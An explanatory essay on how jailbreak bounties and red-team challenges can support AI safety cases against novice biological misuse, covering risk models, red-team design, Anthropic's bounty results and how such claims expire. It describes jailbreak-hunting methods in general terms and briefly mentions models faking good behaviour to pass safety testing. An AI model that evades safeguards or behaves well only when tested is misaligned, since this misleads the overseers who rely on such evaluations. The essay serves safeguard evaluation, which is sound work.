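In the example, a red team tries to get the safeguarded assistant to fulfil a set of harmful requests. Each answer receives a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant gives without safeguards. For each team member, the developer plots the time spent evading safeguards against the number of requests fulfilled. The developer then combines these curves and extends them to longer attacks.

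These curves require more data than a prize contest usually reports. A report that nobody answered all ten questions omits the participant who answered four of them in 30 hours. The developer also has to count time per person. If each participant spends 16 hours, the average in Anthropic's first bounty, the data cover only the first 16 hours of an attack, and the rest of the curve is extrapolated.

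The developer next has to estimate whether the extra time would put attackers off. Let U(t) be a novice's chance of success after t days with an unguarded assistant, and S(t) the chance with a safeguarded one. A novice who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days for r requests. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, then

S(r/Q + E(r)) = U(r/Q).

In words, the novice reaches the same chance of success E(r) days later. The expected damage per year is

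a × D × ∫ S(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The integral is the average chance of success across attackers. The developer subtracts the damage expected if the assistant did not exist, and the remainder is the risk that the assistant adds.

Suppose novices make ten attempts a year, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success if the novice finishes the project and none if they give up early. With an assistant without safeguards, the project takes 120 requests at two a day, or 60 days. Evading safeguards for all 120 requests adds 90 days.

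| | Days to finish | Attackers willing to spend that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 150 | 5% | 0.05 |

The assistant adds 0.38 successes a year without safeguards and 0.03 with them. A developer whose threshold is 0.05 can therefore release it only with safeguards. A challenge can help estimate the 90 days, but not the other inputs.

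### What the challenge has to get right

The 90 days are a safe basis for a decision only if the test was at least as easy to beat as the real system. Clymer and colleagues divide this condition into sub-claims about the requests, the safeguards, the red team and the model.

The requests have to represent what a real attacker would ask. Experts choose them to cover each stage of the route to harm in realistic proportions. They keep the requests from the people building the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the filter to the test. If some requests are too dangerous to show a red team, the developer can use safer substitutes, provided it shows that they are representative, for example by training the safeguards equally thoroughly on both.

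The safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in use. The example departs from this in one debatable way. In deployment, the developer updates its models every 24 hours to block newly found jailbreaks. A red-team member with a universal jailbreak could use it on every request before the next update, so in the test an update also follows every three fulfilled requests. Clymer and colleagues call this a cautious choice because experts judge that a novice can't use more than three answers a day. But someone who collected all the answers on the first day, then worked through them for months, would face weaker safeguards than the red team did. Anthropic considers a similar threat, in which a novice gets a plan in one short session, but isn't confident about how likely it is.

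The red team has to be more skilled on average than the attackers of concern, and at least as well equipped and motivated. The hypothetical developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards and adds bounty participants for variety. Contractors earn a wage plus a bonus for successful attacks, while bounty participants earn money only when they get a request fulfilled. Nobody on the team may own shares in the company, because shareholders gain from a release. Members can search the internet, use other AI models and buy jailbreaks on black markets. Unlike real attackers, they can also start with the easiest requests and see their scores as they go. Professional jailbreakers should easily exceed the skill of novices, but a claim about criminal groups or governments would require a much stronger team.

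Finally, the model has to behave in the test as it does in use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues judged that models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer has to reassess this for each more capable model.

### Testing account bans separately

Participants who keep losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, so the hypothetical developer does not enforce bans in the main test. Instead, it tells participants when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their recorded time.

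A second red team measures how large the penalty should be by trying to open new accounts despite the developer's identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't try, such as using a stolen identity. In the invented example, the 90 days might consist of 60 days of searching plus two days for each of 15 bans.

The exclusion is legitimate because other evidence covers what the main test leaves out. Anthropic's 2025 demo also left out bans, but it provides no such figure to add to the participants' hours.

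### The UK principles and Anthropic's 2025 report

The example follows the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which set out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve and against whom.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
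5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim.

A survived challenge belongs in the third step, alongside automated attacks and tests on fixed sets of requests. The institute also wants third parties to gather or assess the evidence. The order of the steps is useful because a developer that states its requirement first can't later choose one that fits the challenge's result.

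Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that new protections against AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons meet the company's own standard. Much of the report's evidence from human attackers comes from the February 2025 demo, which four people beat. Anthropic estimates that each of them needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50.

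A broken challenge can be more useful to a safety case than an unbroken one, because it measures the effort needed for a break instead of only setting a lower limit on it. The 50-hour average leaves out everyone who gave up, so a typical participant might have needed longer. But if the winner posts the method online, the fastest time matters more than the average.

Anthropic acknowledged that demo participants had attacked an earlier filter, not the one it was about to deploy. The new filter was smaller and had to refuse fewer harmless requests, so it might have been easier to beat. To compare the two, Anthropic replayed successful attacks from earlier bounty testing. The older system, which had withstood thousands of hours of attack, blocked 93.1% of them, and the new one blocked 98.3%. This is encouraging, but replayed attacks don't show how the new filter would fare against people who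 adapt to it. Internal teams and outside partners also attacked pre-release versions directly. Anthropic reported that its bounty and other red-teaming had revealed several jailbreaks and that it had effective fixes for them.

Anthropic also tested whether a jailbreak was useful by asking 24 people without biology experience to plan how to acquire a virus. Those who used a jailbreak on a safeguarded model did no better than those with only internet search, while those who used a model without safeguards did significantly better. Each group had only eight people, and Anthropic cautions that other jailbreaks may preserve more of a model's abilities.

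Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10 to 20% of days, which could mean up to 73 days a year, and it did not conclude from this evidence that its system was unbreakable. It declined to estimate the risk of catastrophe because it had no solid statistics. The challenge therefore supported a claim about obstacles to misuse, and Anthropic never reached a numerical top claim like the one in the example safety case.

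### Four claims from one null result

Suppose a company runs a bounty on version 3 of its assistant's filter from 1 to 30 September 2026. It selects 120 people, who attack by hand through ordinary chat accounts. Twenty of them work for 100 hours each and the other 100 work for four hours each, a total of 2,400 hours. The prize is for one method that gets detailed answers to all ten questions about a biological weapon. Nobody wins, and the best method gets four answers. The company could make any of these claims:

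| Claim | Evidence needed besides the null result |
|---|---|
| A. The assistant is secure. | No test could provide it |
| B. The assistant adds less than the threshold to the yearly risk of a biological attack by novices. | Everything for claim C, plus estimates of attackers' numbers and persistence, the assistant's usefulness to them, other routes to the model, and the company's speed in fixing jailbreaks |
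| C. Most novices would need more than 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak of the filter now in use. | The participants were at least as able as novices, the questions were representative, version 3 is still in use, and automated tools would not speed up the search |
| D. From 1 to 30 September 2026, 120 selected people spent 2,400 hours attacking version 3 by hand through chat accounts. The best method answered four of ten questions. | Accurate logs and fair grading |

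Claim D is the only one that the result supports almost by itself, but outsiders may still have to trust the company's grading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that developers often grade jailbreaks by unpublished criteria and have an incentive to understate their severity. Confidentiality agreements stop participants from disputing the result in public, and Anthropic's confidentiality terms cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose published grading criteria and appeals to an independent expert, which would make claim D easier to believe.

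Claim C depends mainly on the 20 people who worked for 100 hours, since the others had barely started. If the 20 were a random sample of novices, up to about 14% of novices could still succeed within 100 hours, at 95% confidence, so the company can claim that most novices would fail in that time but not that all would. To check the participants' skill, the company could have them attack an older filter that it knows is breakable. If they beat it quickly, their failure against version 3 is stronger evidence for the claim. The company would also have to repeat the test with automated tools, because novices can use them too.

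To support claim B, the company needs the rest of the safety case and also has to look beyond the chat accounts it tested. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends assessing safeguards separately for each major way of offering a model, because the same model can have different protections on different platforms. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from its filters. A challenge to the filters provides no evidence about the risk from exempt users, so the safety case needs evidence about how Anthropic vets them.

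Claim A names no attacker, goal or period, so the company should drop it.

### When the claims expire

Claim D stays true because it describes a past event. Claims B and C are about the present, so several kinds of change can remove their support.

A change to the system, such as a new filter, a new model behind it or a new product, could introduce a weakness that the participants never had a chance to find. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which concerns groups of AI agents, recommends certifying a system again after any change to its model, prompt, resources or operating rules. The same test procedure can be used on the new system, but the old numbers don't apply to it. Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bounty before it deploys a significant change to its filters. For a small patch, rerunning known attacks may be enough.

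New attack methods can make a claim invalid even if the system hasn't changed. UK AISI lists outside developments that can change what users get from a model, including new software for running agents and new ways to bypass safeguards.

More capable AI attackers are already a practical concern. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported in October 2026 that an automated red-teaming system had attempted the questions from bounties that ran between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, it beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. Anthropic has yet to publish the details, so outsiders can't judge how much the system's access or computing power helped. But claim C assumes that people search by hand, so it should lapse once novices can get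 a comparable tool.

A larger population of attackers also weakens the claims. If one person in 10,000 can find a universal jailbreak, a group of 120 will almost certainly not include such a person, but a million users will include about 100, any of whom could share the method with everyone else. Launching in new countries or releasing a free version could invalidate a claim that held for a small group of customers. A rise in black-market prices for jailbreaks could also invalidate it. Anthropic monitors these prices because a rise could make the bounty less effective.

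A jailbreak can become less serious over time if attackers gain other ways to do what it allowed. Anthropic illustrates this in its draft severity scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw discovered in 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew about it would have been severe. Today it would score zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. A developer that updates its safety case should therefore reassess what attackers can do without the model, as well as how well the safeguards hold.

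The company can write these conditions into its safety case in advance. Anthropic's 2025 report names several, including changes in the number of potential attackers and signs that jailbreaks are worth more than Anthropic's bounty pays. Anthropic promises corrective action within 30 days of learning about a change that materially weakens its argument, and a full reassessment at least once a year.

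### Are the estimates too uncertain to use?

Even if all these conditions are met, a critic could object that the risk estimates are mostly guesswork. Nobody has reliable figures for how many people will attempt a biological attack or how long they will persist. In the invented example, if 15% of attackers rather than 5% would spend 150 days, the added risk rises from 0.03 to 0.13 successes a year and the assistant fails the test. Clymer and colleagues describe their method as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Cautious assumptions help, but a developer that is too cautious will raise false alarms and restrict its product for no benefit.

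Sometimes the most uncertain figures, the number of novices and their patience, don't affect the conclusion. In the example, the unguarded assistant cuts the project from 200 days to 60, saving 140 days. If evading the safeguards takes more than 140 days, any novice would finish sooner without the assistant. But showing that evasion takes that long would require a very strong result, with capable people failing after months of individual work.

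More generally, the estimate doesn't have to stay right for long. In the example, the red team keeps attacking after release, and the developer has a month to respond if the estimated risk is heading above the threshold. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests a standing jailbreak bounty as one source of continuous warning. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need a long time to complete an attack. A developer that improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month would be in time.

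This reply is partly persuasive. The three-month figure comes from the same uncertain model, but a developer can measure how quickly it finds and fixes jailbreaks much more easily than it can measure attackers' patience. So far the evidence on speed is mixed. In 2025, Anthropic could train a new filter in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, although deployment could take days. In February 2026, it reported that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since the previous May, but that jailbreaks found privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped. Its investigators had also found none in private online spaces, but Anthropic could not say whether none existed there or the investigators had failed to get in.

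Fast correction also requires someone to read the reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI (now SpaceXAI) a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

If an attacker can cause harm within days, even a prompt response may come too late, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open. The developer would then have to rely much more on the safeguards holding from the first day, and a null result from a challenge is rarely strong enough evidence that they will.
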